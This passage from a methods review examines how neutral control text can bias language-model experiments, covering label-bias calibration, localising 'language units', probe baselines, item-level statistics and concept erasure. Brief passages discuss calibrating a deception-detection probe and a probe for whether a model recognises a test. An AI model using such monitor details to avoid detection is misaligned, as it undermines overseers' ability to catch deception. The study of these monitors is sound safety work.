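where the sum runs over the labels. If "no preference" means exactly 0.5 for each label, the bias for the tweets is ½ (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

Their correction also divides by a measured preference, but they measure it on 20 texts of words drawn at random from the dataset, each as long as an average entry. If that preference is 95% for "hate", a tweet with a 90% probability of hate would score 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 for "hate" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0 for "neutral", so the prediction would be "neutral". Dividing by the preference for random English words would leave the prediction as "hate".

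The table gives average macro-F1 scores on three tweet datasets with large domain bias, which cover hate, irony and offensive language. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over the labels.

| Model and number of examples | No correction | "N/A" | Words from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

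On these tasks, correcting with "N/A" was often worse than not correcting, and without examples it was much worse. Correcting with words from the dataset improved GPT-J's average performance by 20% across all 24 datasets in the study. GPT-3, tested on some of the datasets, improved by 18%.

The new correction had advantages besides domain vocabulary. On average, GPT-J improved when a single random English word replaced "N/A", and again when the random text was longer. On film reviews and similar tasks, correcting with "N/A" had pushed GPT-J towards "Positive". This would happen if GPT-J treated "N/A" as slightly negative, because dividing by too low a probability for "Positive" inflates that label's score for every review. Taking the random words from the dataset instead of from general English brought a further large improvement, and this comparison isolates the effect of the domain.

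Both corrections adjust the model so that an uninformative input makes every label equally likely, which suits a dataset with balanced labels. If 90% of the texts in a dataset were neutral, the correction could make predictions worse. A random mixture of words may also make the correction too strong, because insults could look more hateful without the surrounding sentence than they do in real tweets.

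*Beyond Performance* (2024) compared the two corrections on Llama 2 with fine-tuning the model on 16 labelled examples. It measured label bias separately from performance, which is useful because accuracy can rise while some bias towards one label remains.

### Finding language units with non-words

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of pronounceable non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. Localisation here means finding which parts of a network serve a function.

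They used materials from the brain studies, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. A unit in their study is one entry of the activation after one layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units. They recorded every unit at the last token of each text and ranked the units by

t = (mₛ − mₙ) / √(vₛ/240 + vₙ/240)

where m is the unit's average activation, v is its variance, and the subscripts stand for sentences and non-words. The formula rewards consistency as well as size. A unit with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions has a t of about 2.2, while one with a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has a t of about 5.5 and ranks higher. The units with the highest values, usually the top 1%, are the "language units".

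AlKhamissi and colleagues located such units in 18 models and disabled them in ten. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units. The table gives average scores on three language benchmarks after disabling 1% of the units, for five of the models.

| Model | Intact | Language units disabled | Random units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
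| Phi-3.5 Mini | 77.7 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

In all ten models, disabling the language units reduced performance more than disabling random ones. On BLiMP, a benchmark in which a model chooses the better of two sentences, Gemma 2B fell from 81.1% to 51.6%, close to guessing. Disabling only 0.125% of the units had a large effect on average, though Llama 3.1 8B lost less than two points.

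This is strong evidence that the selected units matter for processing text. It is harder to establish that they are specialised for language. The random units match them in number but not in layer or typical activation size, and disabling units with unusually large activations could do more damage whatever those units represent. Random units also matched on layer and activation size would be a better control. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a different baseline, the units least active during the task.

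AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that poor results on language benchmarks cannot show that a model's language units serve only language. Disabling these units leaves the model unable to understand its input, so it fails at every task presented in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs.

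### What the non-word contrast mixes together

A sentence differs from a string of non-words in several ways at once. It contains familiar words, it has grammar, its words combine into a meaning, and each next word is easier to predict. A unit that responds to any one of these differences can have a high t-value when the two are compared.

The researchers matched length by cutting every text to at most 12 tokens, which may add another difference. Models usually split non-words into more tokens than common words, so a list of non-words probably lost more of its 12 items than a sentence did. The last token would then often fall near the end of a sentence but partway through a list, or even partway through a non-word.

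To separate words from grammar, AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the selected units on new texts of four kinds, also taken from brain research.

| Text | Familiar content words | Grammar | Meaning of a whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled sentences | Yes | No | No |
| Sentences with non-words as content words | No | Yes | No |
| Scrambled non-words | No | No | No |

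The brain's language areas respond most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with lists of real words and grammatical sentences made of non-words in between. The models' language units showed a similar pattern and randomly chosen units did not, so familiar words and grammar both seem to contribute. But the responses are averages over many units. Each unit might respond partly to both, or some might respond only to words and others only to grammar. Separate results for each unit would distinguish these possibilities.

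The researchers also found that the units responded more to natural language than to equations, C++ code or random characters. The comparison with code is the most informative. Code is structured and often predictable, so the units are less likely to be responding to orderly text in general, though code still differs from English in vocabulary.

The same study used two narrower contrasts, with less consistent results. One compared stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both describe something that misrepresents the world, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. The other compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The researchers tested each contrast in ten models and found evidence of specialised units for reasoning about beliefs in four and for demanding problems in three. In Phi-3.5 Mini, disabling the units from the arithmetic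 contrast lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 40.3% to 32.1%, while disabling random units did not lower it. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the arithmetic units and disabling random units had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy from 37.8% to 35.7% and 36.0% respectively.

These models may have language units but often lack units for the other abilities. However, a contrast that varies many properties at once is more likely to find units that matter for something. The amount of material also differed, since the belief contrast used only ten stories of each kind. The results therefore do not show whether non-words worked so reliably because language is especially localised or because they differ from sentences in so many ways.

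*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends the method to beliefs and mathematics. It tests 16 models, five of which also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had stopped at 13 billion. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that different types of grammatical agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, depend on the same units. Studying one part of grammar requires a contrast in which the words stay nearly the same, which lists of non-words cannot provide.

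### Whether removing content made the control neutral

Using templates, empty prompts and non-words removed some confounds but did not provide a neutral input, because a language model has no blank input. The model processes "N/A" or a string of non-words like any other text, and these inputs are unusual enough to have effects of their own. The template "This is the …" is ordinary English, but it still changes the vectors of some words more than others.

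Removing content can also make a control worse if it removes something the control should share with the test text. The tweet experiment is the clearest case, because the correction improved when Fei and colleagues restored the domain's vocabulary. Their random words are full of topical content but lack the sentence-level meaning that the model is supposed to classify. The scrambled sentences in the language experiment similarly keep the words but remove the grammar. Random domain words and scrambled sentences are therefore closer to matched controls than to empty text.

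## When neutral text is a sound control and when it is not

Most of the experiments described so far use neutral text, but often another part of the design removes the main confound. The table compares seven of these experiments.

| Experiment | Job of the neutral text | Main confound | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sentence while thinking of a word (Lindsey, Kowalski and colleagues) | Carrier | The sentence's own topic and wording | Pairing: the same sentence under every instruction |
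| Naming an injected thought (Lindsey) | Carrier | Words that the sentence brings to mind | Neutral wording |
| Finding the altered sentence (Godet, Hahami and colleagues) | Carrier | A preference for one sentence or position | Cycling: the injection goes into each sentence in turn |
| Reading the location with a probe (Rubin and colleagues) | Carrier | Accidental links between passages and labels | Crossing: every passage with every target |
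| Building emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Source of directions to project out | The assigned topics of the stories | Crossing: every emotion with every topic |
| Setting a threshold for deception (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | Baseline for false alarms | Honest text about lying | Matching: honest answers to similar questions |
| Correcting a preference for one label (Zhao and colleagues) | Stand-in for an empty input | The vocabulary of the domain | Matching: random words from the same dataset |

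Neutral wording is the main protection only when the model has to name an injected thought, because in that task the sentence itself can suggest an answer. In the last two rows, neutral text does not remove the confound, so the researcher needs text closer to the test material.

### A probe's score as a sum

A simple model shows how much a neutral comparison can overstate an effect. Suppose a probe gives a text the score

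s = b + t + p + ε

where b is a base level common to all texts, t comes from the topic, p comes from the target property, and ε is noise that averages out over many texts. The figures below are invented scores from a grief probe.

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 0.2 |
| Hospital stories without grief | 1.0 |
| Hospital stories with grief | 1.4 |

The grief stories score 1.2 higher than the neutral sentences but only 0.4 higher than the other hospital stories. The difference of 0.8, two-thirds of the apparent effect, came from the topic. Adding more neutral sentences would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.4.

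The model also predicts that grief stories set in a bus depot should score 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, if the depot adds no more to the score than the topics of the neutral sentences do. A score of 0.2 would mean that the probe responds to grief only in hospitals. The model would then need a term for the interaction between topic and property. A researcher can find out whether the two interact only by crossing them, with grieving and unemotional stories in both settings.

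### When the same sentence appears in both conditions

In the copying experiment, the same sentence appears with and without the instruction to think about a word. If sentence i contributes tᵢ each time, the difference between the two scores is

(b + tᵢ + p + ε₁) − (b + tᵢ + ε₂) = p + (ε₁ − ε₂)

Subtracting the score without the instruction from the score with it cancels the sentence's own contribution, whatever its size. Suppose the instruction is to think about grief. The dog sentence might score 0.2 without the instruction and 0.6 with it, and a sentence about a hospital ward might score 1.0 and 1.4. Both give an effect of 0.4, so the ward sentence is as good a carrier as the dog sentence even though it is far from neutral.

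The argument assumes that the instruction has the same effect on every sentence. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, discuss the equivalent assumption in experiments on people. Some participants respond slowly to everything, which shifts both conditions equally and so cannot create a difference between them. Others react more strongly to the experimental treatment, and a sample with several such people can show an effect that is absent in the wider population. Sentences can also differ in both ways, and comparing the two conditions removes only the first kind of difference.

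Neutral wording reduces interactions between a sentence's topic and the instruction. If a sentence already mentions bread, an instruction to think about bread may add little to an already strong signal. The model may also change the sentence, as Gemma did when it turned the baking bread into "warm material". The text then differs between the conditions, so comparing them no longer cancels out its effect.

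The choice of measure can cause an interaction. Suppose the bread vector points along (0, 1) and the instruction always adds (0, 3) to the activation. For an unrelated sentence with activation (3, 0), the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71. For a sentence about bread with activation (3, 4), it rises from 0.80 to 0.92. The measured effect is about six times larger for the unrelated sentence, even though the instruction changed both activations by the same amount. The dot product with the bread vector would rise by 3 in both cases.

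### A baseline with activity of its own

When neutral text serves as a baseline, its own score does not cancel out, because it appears on only one side of the subtraction. Brain-imaging researchers have had the same difficulty in functional MRI, where they often measure a task by subtracting the activity recorded while the person rests in the scanner.

Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, tested rest as a baseline in studies of memory. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was substantially higher during rest than during several alternative baseline tasks. Subtracting rest therefore reduced, eliminated, or even reversed the measured effects of memory tasks. This happened with both fairly long blocks of rest and the short empty trials in faster experiments.

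Using rest as the baseline can shrink, remove or reverse an effect, even when activity during the memory task stays the same. As an invented example, suppose activity is 3.0 during the memory task and 2.0 during a simple alternative task, a difference of 1.0. If activity at rest is 2.5, the difference from rest is only 0.5. If it is 3.0, the difference is zero, and if it is 3.5, the difference is −0.5.

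*A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* gives two reasons to avoid resting baselines when looking for language areas. Rest doesn't involve the perception and movement that a language task requires, so subtracting it from the task leaves activity from both in the result. Researchers also cannot control or monitor what a person thinks about during rest. Language models process only the input they receive, so this second problem has no close equivalent for them. The first problem still applies, because a neutral control such as a short sentence about a squirrel lacks many features of a long test prompt besides the one under study.

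Neutral sentences could also be a poor baseline for a probe that detects whether a model recognises a test. The model may represent ten unconnected statements about dogs and squirrels as more test-like than an ordinary request, which would raise the baseline score. Subtracting that score could then hide the effect or reverse it. No experiment described here has measured this, but scoring the sentences alongside ordinary requests would be an easy check.

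### One fixed set of sentences

Reusing a published set of sentences makes results easier to compare. The July 2026 replication of the copying experiment used Lindsey's sentences, so any difference between its results and his cannot come from the choice of sentences. Later researchers can also rerun the same test on a new model.

Fixing the control set in advance also prevents researchers from choosing sentences after seeing the results. If there is no real effect and a researcher tries ten independent sets, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

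A fixed set of control sentences passes its flaws on to every study that uses it. If some of the sentences happen to suit a particular method, replications will agree for a reason unrelated to the model's abilities. Lists posted online may also end up in the training data of newer models, along with discussions of the experiments, so a later model may associate a sentence that was unremarkable in 2025 with those experiments.

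The psychologist Herbert Clark made the best-known statistical objection in 1973, in "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy". As Barr and colleagues summarise it, Clark argued that words and sentences have peculiarities just as participants do, and that an analysis must allow for both. Otherwise the results may hold only for the words in the experiment. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that there are too many possible words and sentences for any study to list, so researchers should treat the ones they use as a sample.

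Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with seven cats, each of which tries two recipes a day on four days. This gives 56 measurements, but they reflect the tastes of only seven cats. With more days of testing, we would learn more about these seven cats but very little about cats in general.

The benchmark of Kowalski and colleagues crosses 50 sentences with ten concepts, which gives 500 combinations for each model. These are not 500 independent observations, because each sentence appears ten times and each concept 50 times. Let A be the variance of the effect between sentences, C the variance between concepts, and E the variance left over for individual combinations. If sentences and concepts are random samples, the variance of the average effect is

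A/50 + C/10 + E/500

If A, C and E all equal 1, the variance is 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.002 = 0.122, which gives a standard error of 0.35. Treating the combinations as independent would give a variance of 3/500 and a standard error of 0.08. The correct standard error is 4.5 times as large, and the 500 results give about as much precision as 25 independent ones.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from having only ten concepts. Doubling the number of sentences would reduce the standard error only to 0.33, while doubling the number of concepts would reduce it to 0.27. A researcher who makes a claim about only these ten concepts can leave out C, which lowers the standard error to 0.15, but claims about "what models can do" usually cover more than the concepts tested.

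In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that tests allowing for variation among participants alone, or among items alone, could in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that the tests Clark proposed were very conservative when items or participants varied little, so using them can make a study less able to detect real effects.

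*How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) argues that researchers had misunderstood Clark's criticism. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary in seminar slides, Clark's correction assumes that researchers draw the items in each condition randomly and independently, but in practice they often match items or rotate them through the conditions. This greatly reduces the bias, and if they do it carefully, an ordinary analysis by participants is enough.

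The reply works for a sentence's own contribution, which cancels completely when the same sentence appears in both conditions. It is less convincing when the instruction's effect varies between sentences. Barr and colleagues recommend an analysis that lets the size of the effect vary between items whenever each item appears in both conditions, as in the copying experiment. In their simulations, analyses that allowed only for differences in overall level between items could have very high false-positive rates.

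A fixed set of sentences is therefore compatible with Clark's argument, as long as researchers report how much the effect varies between sentences and between concepts. Reusing the set makes results comparable but cannot show that they hold for other sentences.

### Matched controls, new topics and more neutral sets

A matched control directly estimates the 0.4 in the grief example, but someone has to write it and know which confounds to match. Even Keeman's carefully paired college-fund scenes differ in the theft.

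A control can also match the test text too closely. If a researcher regards distress at a death as part of grief, using a control story with the same death and distress would subtract part of the grief being measured. The remaining difference would be small even for a very good probe. Researchers can't use statistics alone to decide what belongs to grief and what merely accompanies it, so they have to define the property before writing the control.

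Testing on new topics takes more text, because every topic needs examples with and without the property. The researcher also has to hold data out of training or collect more. But the test can reveal interactions between topic and property that one matched comparison would miss. For example, a probe that detects grief only in text about hospitals would pass a matched test on hospital text but fail on text about a bus depot.

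Using several neutral sets is the easiest option, since a researcher can write another hundred plain sentences in an afternoon. If the result changes from set to set, the choice of sentences matters. Agreement is less informative, because neutral sets can agree almost perfectly and still all be wrong in the same direction. In the grief example, a second set that scored 0.3 would give a contrast of 1.1, close to the original 1.2, but most of that contrast would still come from the hospital setting.

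### Erasing a labelled confound

Researchers can also remove the confound from the activations without writing new text. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with single-vector embeddings of whole documents. If a political scientist groups senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by embedding similarity, many groups will contain mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries, whatever the subject. Fan and colleagues treat each embedding as the sum of the content of interest, observed confounders, unobserved confounders and noise.

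Their method has three steps:

1. Label every document with the confounder, such as its source or language.
2. Use an existing algorithm called LEACE to find the matrix P that changes the embeddings x as little as possible while removing all linear relation to the label c:

   minimise E‖Px − x‖² subject to Cov(Px, c) = 0

3. Apply P to every embedding, and add a constant vector that keeps the overall average where it was.

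On the data used to find P, no linear classifier can then do better than always predicting the most common label.

Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models. For political texts in 21 subject categories, they measured purity, which is high when each group contains texts from a single category. For court cases, they measured how often a search with one summary of a case returned the other summary of that case first. The table shows some of the results.

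| Texts | Label erased | Embedding model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspaper articles | Source | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Executive orders and newspaper articles | Source | E5-small | Purity | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| US Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | Source | E5-small | Found first | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Swiss court cases, German and Italian | Language | E5-large | Found first | 0.175 | 0.826 |

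Erasure helped in nearly every comparison, though not always by much. It helped most when a large share of the variance in the embeddings lay along a single direction (r = 0.79). In the German and French court cases, that direction separated the two languages almost exactly.

To check whether erasure damages other information, the researchers also applied the matrices from the political and legal texts to standard retrieval and similarity benchmarks, using two models. Performance did not fall. Removing principal components instead gave less consistent improvements and sharply reduced benchmark performance. Erasure uses a label, so it can target the part of a large direction that relates to the confound. The poor results from removing principal components are a reason to be cautious about projecting out the main components of neutral text, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, although they cleaned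 concept vectors and not whole embeddings.

The method's need for labels is also its main weakness, because it cannot remove a confound that nobody has recorded. When Fan and colleagues replaced the labels with automatically generated features, they found no measurable improvement. The method also failed to help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which had only a handful of articles.

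Erasure can also remove part of the target property. Suppose 50 stories take place in hospitals and 50 take place elsewhere, and 40 of the hospital stories involve grief, compared with 10 of the others. For simplicity, let each embedding have one coordinate for hospitals and one for grief, each either 0 or 1. The average grief coordinate is 0.8 for hospital stories and 0.2 for the others. Erasing the hospital label makes both averages 0.5 by subtracting 0.3 from the grief coordinate of every hospital story and adding 0.3 to that of every other story.

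Within each setting, stories with grief still score 1 higher than stories without it, so a probe can still find the difference. But a hospital story with grief now scores 0.7, while a story with grief set elsewhere scores 1.3. If all the hospital stories involved grief and none of the others did, the grief and hospital coordinates would be identical, and erasure would delete both. The method therefore depends on having some hospital stories without grief or some stories with grief set elsewhere, the same kind of text that a matched control or a new topic would supply.

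In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested erasure more strictly, using separate parts of the data to find a concept's directions, train probes and test them. In BERT, LEACE removed nearly all linear information about gender and profession, even on new data. In HuBERT, a speech model, LEACE left some information behind on unseen data, and none of the five methods they compared could confine information about the speaker to a small set of directions that also worked for new speakers. Directions found for one set of topics may likewise fail on new topics. Erasing "hospital" is weak evidence about whether a probe will respond to funerals, or to a hospice that appeared in none of the labelled text.

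The same study found that removing the directions used by an ordinary linear classifier left much of the information about the concept in place, even though those directions were enough to predict it. Activations can contain redundant information, so a researcher who erases one topic direction should train a new topic probe on separate data before assuming that the topic is gone.

### When neutral text is still preferable

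Neutral sentences are a good choice when the same text appears in every condition and the researcher changes only an instruction or an injection. This design already controls for most effects of the text, and plain wording keeps the text from naming or suggesting the concept. Matched stories would take more work and control for little more. Neutral sentences also suit localisation, where cycling already fixes the score expected from the text alone at 1/k.

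Neutral sentences are also useful for a first test of a new probe. If grief stories score no higher than neutral sentences, matched controls are usually not worth writing, unless there is reason to think that the topic and the property affect the score in opposite directions. A higher score justifies writing matched controls, but it shows only that something in the stories raises the score.

One neutral set can serve many concepts. Writing matched controls for the 171 emotions in Sofroniew et al. would have taken a lot of work, and the resulting vectors would not have shared a baseline that cancels when they are compared.

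Ordinary text is also the right control when the question is about ordinary text. If a company wants to know how often a deception probe will raise a false alarm in everyday chat, it should measure the rate on a representative sample of such chat. Honest summaries of fraud trials would not measure that rate, though they would be an important test if the probe will also read legal documents.

### Checking a neutral set

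A few checks can reveal most of the problems described above, and they are cheap compared with running the experiment.

1. Look for related meanings as well as exact words, such as "bubble wrap" for "plastic". A second language model can rate how closely each sentence relates to each concept, and the researcher can exclude the closest pairs before running the experiment.
2. Run the sentences with no injection or instruction, because the measured score can differ from the one expected from guessing, as it did in Rubin and colleagues' zero-strength trials.
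3. Score the set against other plausible baselines, such as ordinary requests and unemotional text on the test topic. If the baselines differ by as much as the effect under study, report the effect against each of them.
4. Compare length, number of tokens, punctuation and layout with the test text. "The dog barks loudly" differs from a paragraph of fiction in all of these before its meaning comes into question.
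5. Report the effect for every sentence and recalculate the average with each one left out. If the average over 50 sentences is 0.4 and one sentence has an effect of 10, leaving that sentence out halves the average to 0.2.
6. Repeat the main result with a second set, preferably from a different writer and in a different form. If the first set consists of short present-tense statements, the second could use questions or longer passages. Decide in advance how to treat disagreement between the two sets, so that the more favourable one does not become the main result afterwards.
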